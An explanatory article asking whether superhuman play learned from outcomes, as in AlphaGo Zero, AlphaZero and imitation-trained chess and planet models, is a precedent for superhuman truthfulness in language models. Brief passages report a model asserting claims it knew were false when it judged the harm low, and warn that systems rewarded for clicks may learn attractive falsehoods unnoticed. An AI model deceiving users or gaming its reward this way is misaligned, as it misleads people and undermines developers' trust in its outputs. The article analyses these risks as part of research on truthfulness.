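# Superhuman skill learned from outcomes and experiments, and whether it is a precedent for superhuman truthfulness

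## What would superhuman truthfulness be, and why look to games and science for it?

A hypothetical AI system with superhuman truthfulness would make true, informative statements and avoid false ones on questions that people cannot reliably settle themselves. The idea mainly concerns language models, which write text on almost any subject and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Much of the hope for superhuman truthfulness comes from AI systems with narrower tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from shapes that laboratories had measured, and several recent weather models learned to forecast from decades of weather records. All of these systems learned without anyone having to judge their outputs.

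A *training signal* is the information a learning system gets about how good its output was. AlphaGo Zero's signal was an *outcome*, a result that the rules of a game, or the world, determine regardless of what anyone thinks of the output. AlphaFold and the weather models learned from *ground truth*, a record of what is or was the case that a program can use to score an output. Language models have mostly learned from other kinds of signal.

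### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The first stage of its training, pretraining, uses text written mostly by people. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares this stage to autocomplete. The network processes a document one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable in similar contexts. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. It is a form of *imitation learning*, which trains a system to reproduce what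 people did or wrote.

After pretraining, a network tends to continue the text of a user's instructions instead of following them, so developers train it further. They may give it good human answers to imitate. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries outputs and training makes those that earn more reward more likely.

The reward can come from people's preferences or from a check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the later training of a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that uses a check instead. The formal difference is small. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a checking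 function replaces the reward model. The function might, for example, give 1 if the model's answer y equals the known answer y\* and 0 otherwise.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version of the procedure. The model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This weight determines how much training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers, no person reads them, and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

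This works where a program can check the answer, as with a sum whose answer is known or code that can be run. Yang and colleagues write that open-ended questions allow no such check, so developers fall back on learned reward models or use other language models as judges. The leading companies also still use human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, lists web text, other datasets and text from other models as training material, and says that crowd workers help improve the company's models by choosing between outputs.

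### Competence, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

*Competence* is the ability to do a task well. A chess program that finds the winning move is competent at chess, even though it makes no statements.

*Truthfulness* is saying what is true and avoiding what is false. A model that gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 °C is truthful on that point, and the way to check is to look at water. *Honesty* is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. An ancient astronomer who taught that the sun circles the earth was honest, and wrong. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the distinction into logical form and add a third property:

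- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Evans and colleagues take no strong position on the hard question of what counts as a machine's belief. They expect that, on a good account, a system's beliefs would predict its behaviour where it acts competently and would correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, partly because outsiders can check statements more easily than beliefs. They also note that training for honesty leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded both for honesty and for stating a certain falsehood can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

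*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days will see rain on about seventy of them. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster in a place where rain falls on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. A *proper scoring rule* measures more than calibration. It scores probability forecasts so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and states q expects a score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is lowest, at 0.21, when q is 0.7. Claiming certainty of rain would give an expected score of 0.30.

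Superhuman truthfulness has to include being informative, because a system can avoid saying anything false by saying nothing. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, counts "No comment" as a truthful answer. A system that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by that definition, so the test also scores informativeness.

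Developers now measure some of these properties separately, and they do not always improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of factual questions from 41 topics, which the model had to answer from memory or decline. Its accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher because it declined less often. The document also reports a separate test, MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has expressed elsewhere, whether or not that belief is true.

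### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" can mean better than a typical person, better than the best expert, or better than the pooled knowledge of a whole field. In medicine, a model that can recall the symptoms of several thousand diseases outdoes a typical person. To outdo the best expert, it might have to recognise a rare heart condition more reliably than any living cardiologist. It could do both using only knowledge already in the medical literature. To outdo the whole field, it would have to state correctly something nobody has found, such as the cause of an unexplained disease.

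Language models met the lowest standard early on some measures. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, averaged 44% on a wide range of standardised tests, which Evans and colleagues note was well above the score of human crowd workers. They hope that systems will eventually meet the highest standard, communicating theories and insights that people would struggle to produce even with plenty of time and data. Such claims are hard to verify because no one can look up the answer. One way to check them is a *blind test*, in which predictors submit their predictions before they have access to the answer.

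### Why human text and human ratings might set a ceiling

Lin and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on the question of what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, generated the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror. The answer from a model with 6.7 billion parameters was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The largest, with 175 billion, generated a superstition: "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck."

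They call this an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that has high likelihood in the text the model learned from. A model gives such answers because it has learned that text well. By contrast, when GPT-3 was asked for 1,241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had learned its training text too poorly, and a bigger model should make fewer mistakes of that kind. The pretraining penalty, −log p, is a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of what the writer will say next. If six in ten documents that mention a broken mirror go on to mention bad luck, the best possible forecast gives bad luck a 60% probability, whether or not breaking a mirror causes it.

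The test had 817 questions of this sort. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, and 21% both truthfully and informatively. One person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94% and 87%. Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

The questions were deliberately hard for GPT-3. For about half of them, Lin and colleagues discarded any that it consistently answered correctly, so the 58% figure is a poor guide to how often it was wrong in ordinary use. Larger models did better on questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, which suggests that imitation, rather than odd phrasing, caused their errors on the original questions. By 2023, Bowman could list telling common misconceptions from facts among language models' demonstrated abilities, but the earlier results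 are still the clearest illustration of what the pretraining objective rewards.

Imitation has a second, less obvious drawback. People write "I don't know" when they don't know something. Evans and colleagues point out that a model's gaps in knowledge are different, so copying people does not teach it when to admit ignorance.

Human ratings loosen the constraint, because raters can recognise better answers than they could write. Bowman gives this as one of two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound for language models. The other is that they train on far more text than anyone could read. Training on ratings is still limited by what raters can recognise. That limit may be lower than it looks. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a paper on training models to stay consistent with evidence, says that human feedback often rewards plausibility over verifiability. The limit also becomes more restrictive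 as the questions get harder. Evans and colleagues compare a person judging a very advanced system to a hunter-gatherer asked whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make the bluntest version of the ceiling argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on AlphaGo. They call a rating "prejudgement" when someone gives it before seeing what an action leads to, and they argue that a system trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. A system trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. A thousand years ago it would have reasoned in theistic terms, and 300 years ago in Newtonian ones. Silver and Sutton say that people got past each of these by making hypotheses, running experiments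 and looking at the results, and that a machine would have to do the same.

### The proposal in *Truthful AI*

Evans and colleagues had taken up the same difficulty for truthfulness four years earlier. They asked how a system could learn to state truths about science, engineering or philosophy that people could not have produced, if people are the source of ground truth. One part of their answer is to look for tasks that demand superhuman performance and reward truthfulness indirectly, without human supervision. These tasks would require AI systems to communicate complex ideas to one another. They might take place in the physical world or in a *simulator*, a program that computes what follows from an action and so makes experience easy to generate. They might also involve mathematics, controlling a computer, or debate between systems.

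They give no worked example, so this one is invented. One system surveys the ground in a simulated valley and sends a message to another, which designs a bridge. Both earn a reward if the bridge stands. If the message is wrong about the soil, the bridge falls and neither system is rewarded. Nobody grades the messages for truth, but over many bridges, accurate ones lead to more reward. The idea is based on self-play, where a program earns reward only for winning and learns useful concepts about the game along the way.

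A system that learned to be accurate because accuracy was rewarded in one task may not be accurate outside that task. Evans and colleagues therefore expect such systems to also need direct supervision, with rewards based on evaluations of statements they make in real-world contexts. AI evaluators would take over a growing share of this work from people.

The choice of task matters a great deal because some real-world outcomes, such as clicks on a headline, don't depend on whether the headline is true. Silver and Sutton say the world is full of signals that could serve as rewards, including exam results, energy consumption, profit, sales and likes. Evans and colleagues use clicks and sales as their examples of how training could go wrong, because a system rewarded for clicks may learn to write attractive falsehoods, perhaps without its developers noticing.

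### The argument from precedent

Put together, the successes in games and science and the proposal for language models make an argument with four premises:

1. Systems trained on outcomes have surpassed people.
2. A training signal independent of human judgement made this possible.
3. Such a signal, or a substitute for it, exists for factual claims in general.
4. A system trained on it would report what it learned.

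If all four hold, developers could train a language model to be superhumanly truthful. Here "outcomes" covers measurements and weather records as well as game results.

The first premise is well documented, but what it supports depends on which people the systems surpassed, and by which of the three standards. The second premise is that the systems surpassed people because of the source of the signal, rather than because of the computing power, the data or something peculiar to the tasks.

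The third extends the argument beyond the kind of domain where the successes happened. Go is a *closed domain*, a task whose possible situations, moves and criterion of success are all specified in advance. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of AlphaZero's generation did not move from closed problems to open-ended ones, but they expect newer agents to do so. "Factual claims in general" include claims about why a war began, whether a drug will harm its users in thirty years, and what a historical figure intended.

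The fourth premise has no counterpart in Go. A Go program's move is its whole output, so the question of whether it reports the move sincerely doesn't arise. A language model can have information that its answers leave out or contradict. Anthropic found that when Claude Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. The first three premises would at best produce what *Truthful AI* calls an undeluded system, and honesty has to come from the fourth.

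## Can a model that only imitates people become more accurate than they are?

A model that only imitates people can become more accurate than any one of them, mainly because mistakes they don't share cancel out. The size of this gain matters for the second premise of the argument from precedent, which is that AI systems surpassed people because their training signal didn't depend on human judgement. If imitation alone could produce as large a gain, the signal would explain less of their success.

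Imitation learning doesn't usually aim to beat the expert, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). One of its more ordinary benefits is that a copy can run faster than a slow expert program.

### Chess learned from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained to imitate chess players could play better than they do. They trained several versions of ChessFormer, a 50-million-parameter network, to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. They did not give it the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The training games came only from players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the version. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post of the same title, put the average player's rating at around 1500.

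The results depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among its outputs. In the usual method, a program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the numbers to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.001, the model almost always picks the most probable move.

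At that lowest temperature, the versions with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. They beat their limits only at low temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues give a short proof of why. Suppose a network imitates its sources perfectly and every source contributes equally to every position. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. If three players find the right move in 40%, 50% and 60% of positions, a perfect imitator of all three finds it in 50%.

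Lowering the temperature helps because weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same positions. The most common move in a position is therefore often better than a typical player's move. For the version with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions.

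The version with a rating limit of 1500 didn't play better than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. A 1000-rated player may play roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated player is more than scattered mistakes. They found that moves became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits their explanation, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred many times, which excluded most of the middle of the game. All three versions ended up near 1500, so it's also possible that a network of this size, trained this way, would have struggled to get much further on any human games.

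ChessFormer played better than the weak players it imitated, but only about as well as an average player. In Go, a network that DeepMind trained on human games was weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

At a very low temperature, an imitator in effect takes a vote among its sources. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

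Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. It comes to about 98%. With three people instead of 101, it would be only 65%.

When there are many possible wrong answers, the right answer can be the most common one even if far fewer than half of people give it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, and the errors were random. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 experts got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the true answer, while the other 80 gave many different false ones.

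None of this works if the sources make the same mistake. Suppose 70 of the 101 people learned a false answer from the same schoolbook. The majority is then wrong, and adding a thousand more people who read that book makes the false answer more probable. Lowering the temperature also makes things worse, because an imitator that gives the true answer about 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 would almost never give it near zero. The superstition about broken mirrors is a shared error of this kind.

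### Who writes the text

A misconception that most people hold can appear in only a minority of the text a model learns to imitate, because people who understand the subject may write more about it. Suppose 90 people in 100 misunderstand a tax rule and the other ten are accountants who understand it. If the 90 write one page each about the rule and the accountants write twenty each, 200 of the 290 pages are right, and so is the model's most probable answer. If the accountants write only five pages each, 90 of the 140 pages are wrong, and the model's most probable answer is the misconception.

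Abreu and colleagues also simulated experts who each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts but mostly wrote about their own areas. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy rose the more closely the experts stuck to what they knew. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, thinks language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know. He points to conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate.

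Imitators can also combine different people's knowledge to work out things that none of them knows. Cunningham shows this with a simple linear model, and a made-up farming example has the same arithmetic. One farmer knows that a field yields 10 tonnes with both fertiliser and irrigation, and 7 with irrigation alone. Another knows that it yields 10 with both, and 6 with fertiliser alone. Neither farmer knows the yield without fertiliser or irrigation. A model that has read both farmers' records, and assumes that the two effects add, can work out that it is 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 tonnes.

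This is harder for real networks. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model questions that needed two facts from different experts, such as which country a person's employer is based in. The model got 34% right when it had to answer directly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

Cunningham distinguishes two ways a model could beat the best human. It could have a lower average error than any single person, which averaging and specialisation can achieve. Or it could beat, on each question, the person who answers that question best. This is closer to outdoing a whole field, and requires something more, such as combining facts or finding a pattern that people have missed. In 2023 he knew of no clear case of a language model finding such a pattern. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their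 framework, and Zhang and colleagues say their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Brahe's records and Kepler's laws

The best argument that imitation could go further is that people record things they observe but don't understand. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used the measurements to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never worked out. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, imagine an AI that has read only texts from before 1602, has never heard of Brahe, and has to predict each entry in his journal. From Earth, Mars sometimes seems to stop and travel backwards. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the network helped predict when that would happen, even though Brahe couldn't have explained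 it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that learning to predict people is enough, in principle, to surpass them.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can choose two prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a reader has to factor it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. His other examples include the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events no one could have foreseen.

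Commenters on that essay objected that you can't tell from the difficulty of a training task how well a particular network will do it. That seems right, so the argument shows only that training keeps rewarding better predictions past the human level. A network may still never make them.

The argument also depends on whether the records contain observations or only opinions. Mars's position didn't depend on what Brahe believed, so his measurements were ground truth, apart from errors in measuring and copying. But he believed that the sun circles the earth, and a model predicting his arguments for that belief would do best by learning what he thought, however well it could predict Mars. Similarly, a model trained on modern text can learn something from a rainfall table or a drug trial result that the author didn't know, but it would mostly learn what essayists believe from a thousand essays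 on why a war began, except where the essays quote documents or report events.

The line between imitation and learning from ground truth is therefore not sharp, since pretraining on human text includes some of both. But people choose which observations to record and publish, so even a perfect predictor of the records would reflect those choices.

Getting the model to state its better predictions is a separate problem. Cunningham compares two ways of prompting a model that has found a pattern in the sky that astronomers don't know about. If asked where Venus will be on June 16th, the model should give the answer an astronomer would give, because that is the text likely to follow the question. If the prompt is the start of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give the true position, because that is what such a record would contain.

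### Tests with simulated planets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the Brahe experiment. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences to predict the next position. On new sequences, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

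They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that matched them, it found a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance. Vafa and colleagues think the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than one general law. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this kind of failure in a note, but they treat it as a shortcoming of current models, not a problem for the principle.

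Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added small random errors to the training inputs so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. When the network could see 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity. They could read the forces that well only when they restricted the network to the last two positions.

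This partly supports the Brahe argument, because a network trained only to predict positions arrived at something like Kepler's ellipses. But training it to predict didn't favor going on to Newton's forces. The version that used ellipses predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues call the two-position restriction a minimal assumption, but they chose it because they knew the form of Newton's laws. They also had to know what to look for inside the network, which didn't produce any equations. They didn't repeat the earlier test of whether the network could apply what it had learned to new tasks.

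### When the record leaves something out

The people a model imitates sometimes relied on information that was never recorded. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The record shows only whether the trader bought or sold, and that each trade made a profit. A model that imitates these trades buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. If rises and falls are equally common, it loses money half the time. More records of the same kind don't help, because they also leave out what the trader knew.

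Language models can fail in the same way. A model with no information about who wrote a paper may output "Maxwell" as a guess, and then use that guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. The name would have been good evidence in text by people who had seen the paper.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can overcome such problems by acting, seeing what happens, and training on the results. They illustrate a related problem with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. When people play at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, because most players who start that way later choose a heart and lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although a diamond is the best first move.

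However, when the model does start with a diamond, it always continues with two more, because every winner who started that way did. If it plays many games and trains on its own wins, half of those wins start with a diamond. After another round of play and training, the share is two thirds, then four fifths, and it keeps approaching 100% without anyone supplying new examples of good play.

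## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero surpass human players without human games?

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. The card-playing model that Douglas and colleagues describe also learned from its own play, by imitating the games it won. Learning this way would be slow in Go, because a game often lasts more than 200 moves and even the winner usually makes some poor ones. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned both from who won and from a search through the possible consequences of each move.

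Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player removes a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for a program to examine one by one.

### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the loop works. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a value v, which forecasts the result for the player about to move. The value ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

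A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and at each step follows the move a with the highest Q(a) + U(a). Q(a) is the average of the network's forecasts for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U(a) is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

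U(a) = k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The search tries a move early if the network favours it. If the move's continuations turn out badly, Q(a) falls and later simulations try other moves.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network outputs p = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and v = 0.2. The network gives the second move the highest probability, but the search finds a strong reply to that move. When the search ends, 1,120 simulations have followed the first move, 320 the second and 160 the third. These shares, π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), are the search's improved version of p. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its move at random in these proportions so that its games include a variety of positions.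 After that, it plays the move with the most simulations.

When the game ends, the program scores the board by the rules. Every position in the game then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. Like the score for rain forecasts, it is lowest on average when v is the true expected result. The second term is the penalty used in pretraining a language model, but its target is the search's move probabilities instead of the next word a person wrote. The third term, called regularisation, keeps the network's parameters, θ, small so that the network is less likely to fit chance details of particular games. Here c is a small constant, 0.0001.

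If the player in the example went on to win, z is 1 and the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.7 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.5 + 0.1 log 0.2), or 0.84 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 1.14. The loss before regularisation is therefore about 1.78. An update that reduces it raises v and shifts probability from the second and third moves to the first. The second term can't fall below 0.80, its value when p equals π. Each update averaged over 2,048 positions, so no single game changed the network much.

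The adjusted network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets for the next round of training. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has compared this loop to amplification, his proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. As a safeguard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero switched to a new version of the network for generating self-play games only if that version won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

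At first the network's forecasts are meaningless, and so are searches that rely on them. The first reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine the result. Once the network can recognise won and lost positions near the end, searches from slightly earlier positions can use those forecasts, and the network can gradually become accurate for positions closer to the opening.

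### Self-play compared with human games

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The second run used a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. That version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

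The Elo scale turns such results into ratings, with a lead of 200 points meaning about a 75% chance of winning.

| Program | Did it learn from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

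The last row shows that training alone did not produce all of AlphaGo Zero's strength. Without search, the fully trained network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, so looking ahead during play added more than 2,000 Elo points.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that the technique is more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain it. The best evidence for this is an experiment in the main paper, in which Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players on an online Go server. It predicted 60.4% of them, more than any earlier system, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

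So a network can become better at predicting experts' moves without becoming the better player, as the limits of ChessFormer also suggest. But the experiment can't show how much of the self-taught network's advantage came from using outcomes, because that network also had a growing supply of new games and better targets, which came from a search at every position rather than from the single move a person chose.

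AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used features of the position that people had designed. It lost to AlphaGo Zero but was still far stronger than any professional. Evidently, a program that starts by imitating people can still surpass them, as long as it goes on to learn from results. Language models are also trained first by imitation and then from results.

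AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players already knew. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours, it was playing for territory and influence. It later found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played new variations on them more often. Human beginners are taught early about ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture it, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

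### Chess, shogi and a program without the rules

In December 2017 DeepMind applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the algorithm, to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each game with almost the same settings. They changed z to allow for draws, which count as 0. They also dropped the 400-game test of new versions and instead kept updating one network.

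AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. During training, 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated games and another 64 trained the network. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 against Stockfish and drew 72. It won 90 against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, and beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because the network directed its search to the promising ones. Researchers have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught some of these concepts to chess grandmasters.

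AlphaZero's chess win over Stockfish was less one-sided than it looks. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, calculates that the score equals a lead of only about 100 Elo points. It also reports widespread criticism of the match conditions, which gave Stockfish a fixed minute for every move and little memory for storing its calculations, and left it without its usual opening library or endgame tables.

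Chess also raises a problem for the second premise of the argument from precedent, that a signal independent of human judgement made superhuman performance possible. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It evaluated positions using features that grandmasters had designed, such as king safety, and Stockfish still relied on such features in 2017. Fast search made up for what human judgement missed. The same approach didn't work in Go, where programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo (Plaat 2020, *Learning to Play*). The premise is therefore much stronger for Go than for chess. But even Deep Blue relied on the exact rules of chess for its search, and those rules don't depend on opinion.

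MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, no longer needed the rules to look ahead. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another predicts how the list will change after a given move, and a third estimates p and v from the new list. The search runs entirely on these predictions. Training adjusts all three parts together so that the predicted values, moves and rewards match those from actual play. The lists don't have to describe a board, as long as they are useful for choosing moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and also learned Atari video games. It still had to practise on a working copy of each game, which supplied the legal moves at each turn and the final result.

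### What people still supplied

"Without human knowledge" has a precise meaning in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues list what the program was given about Go:

- the exact rules, including which moves are legal and what position each one leads to
- a method for scoring any finished game
- the fact that the board is a grid, which they built into the network's design
- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference

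AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board, since chess and shogi lack it. Engineers also chose the type of network, which came from image recognition, and an automatic procedure tuned the search settings. No one gave the programs opinions about which moves or positions are good.

Under the usual human rules, Go players can stop before every boundary is settled and agree on which stones are dead. A program can't learn from millions of games if someone has to judge each one, so DeepMind used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite score. Even in Go, people had to restate what counts as winning in a form a machine could apply.

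### How close is superhuman play to correct play?

The best Go programs are much stronger than the best human players, but a top player with a handicap can still beat one. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won a three-game match 2–1 against KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Shin received a two-stone handicap, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of that handicap at about 17 points. It also reports that Shin had five hours, while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and KataGo would probably have done better with more time.

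Beating people is also a different standard from playing correctly. In chess, a correct move preserves the best result a player can force against any defence. Nobody knows the correct moves for the whole game, but computers have worked them out for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The resulting tables provide a ground truth that doesn't depend on human opinion.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaZero's method, against endgame tablebases, which record the result of perfect play from each position. It counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 simulations a move, Leela made no mistakes in about 54,000 positions with three pieces. In 20.6 million positions with four pieces, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000. Without search,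 the network made 47,581.

Some of the remaining mistakes were hard to correct. In one position, the network gave a higher probability and a higher value to a king move that only draws than to either of two winning moves, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the error. The network was also less accurate on types of position that are rare in the tables, perhaps because it had seen few of them in training.

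Endgames with four pieces are an easy test for Leela, because its search can often reach the end of the game. *Truth From Zero?* notes that some wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves. Middlegame positions are even harder to check, and Leela's accuracy in simple endings is weak evidence of its accuracy there.

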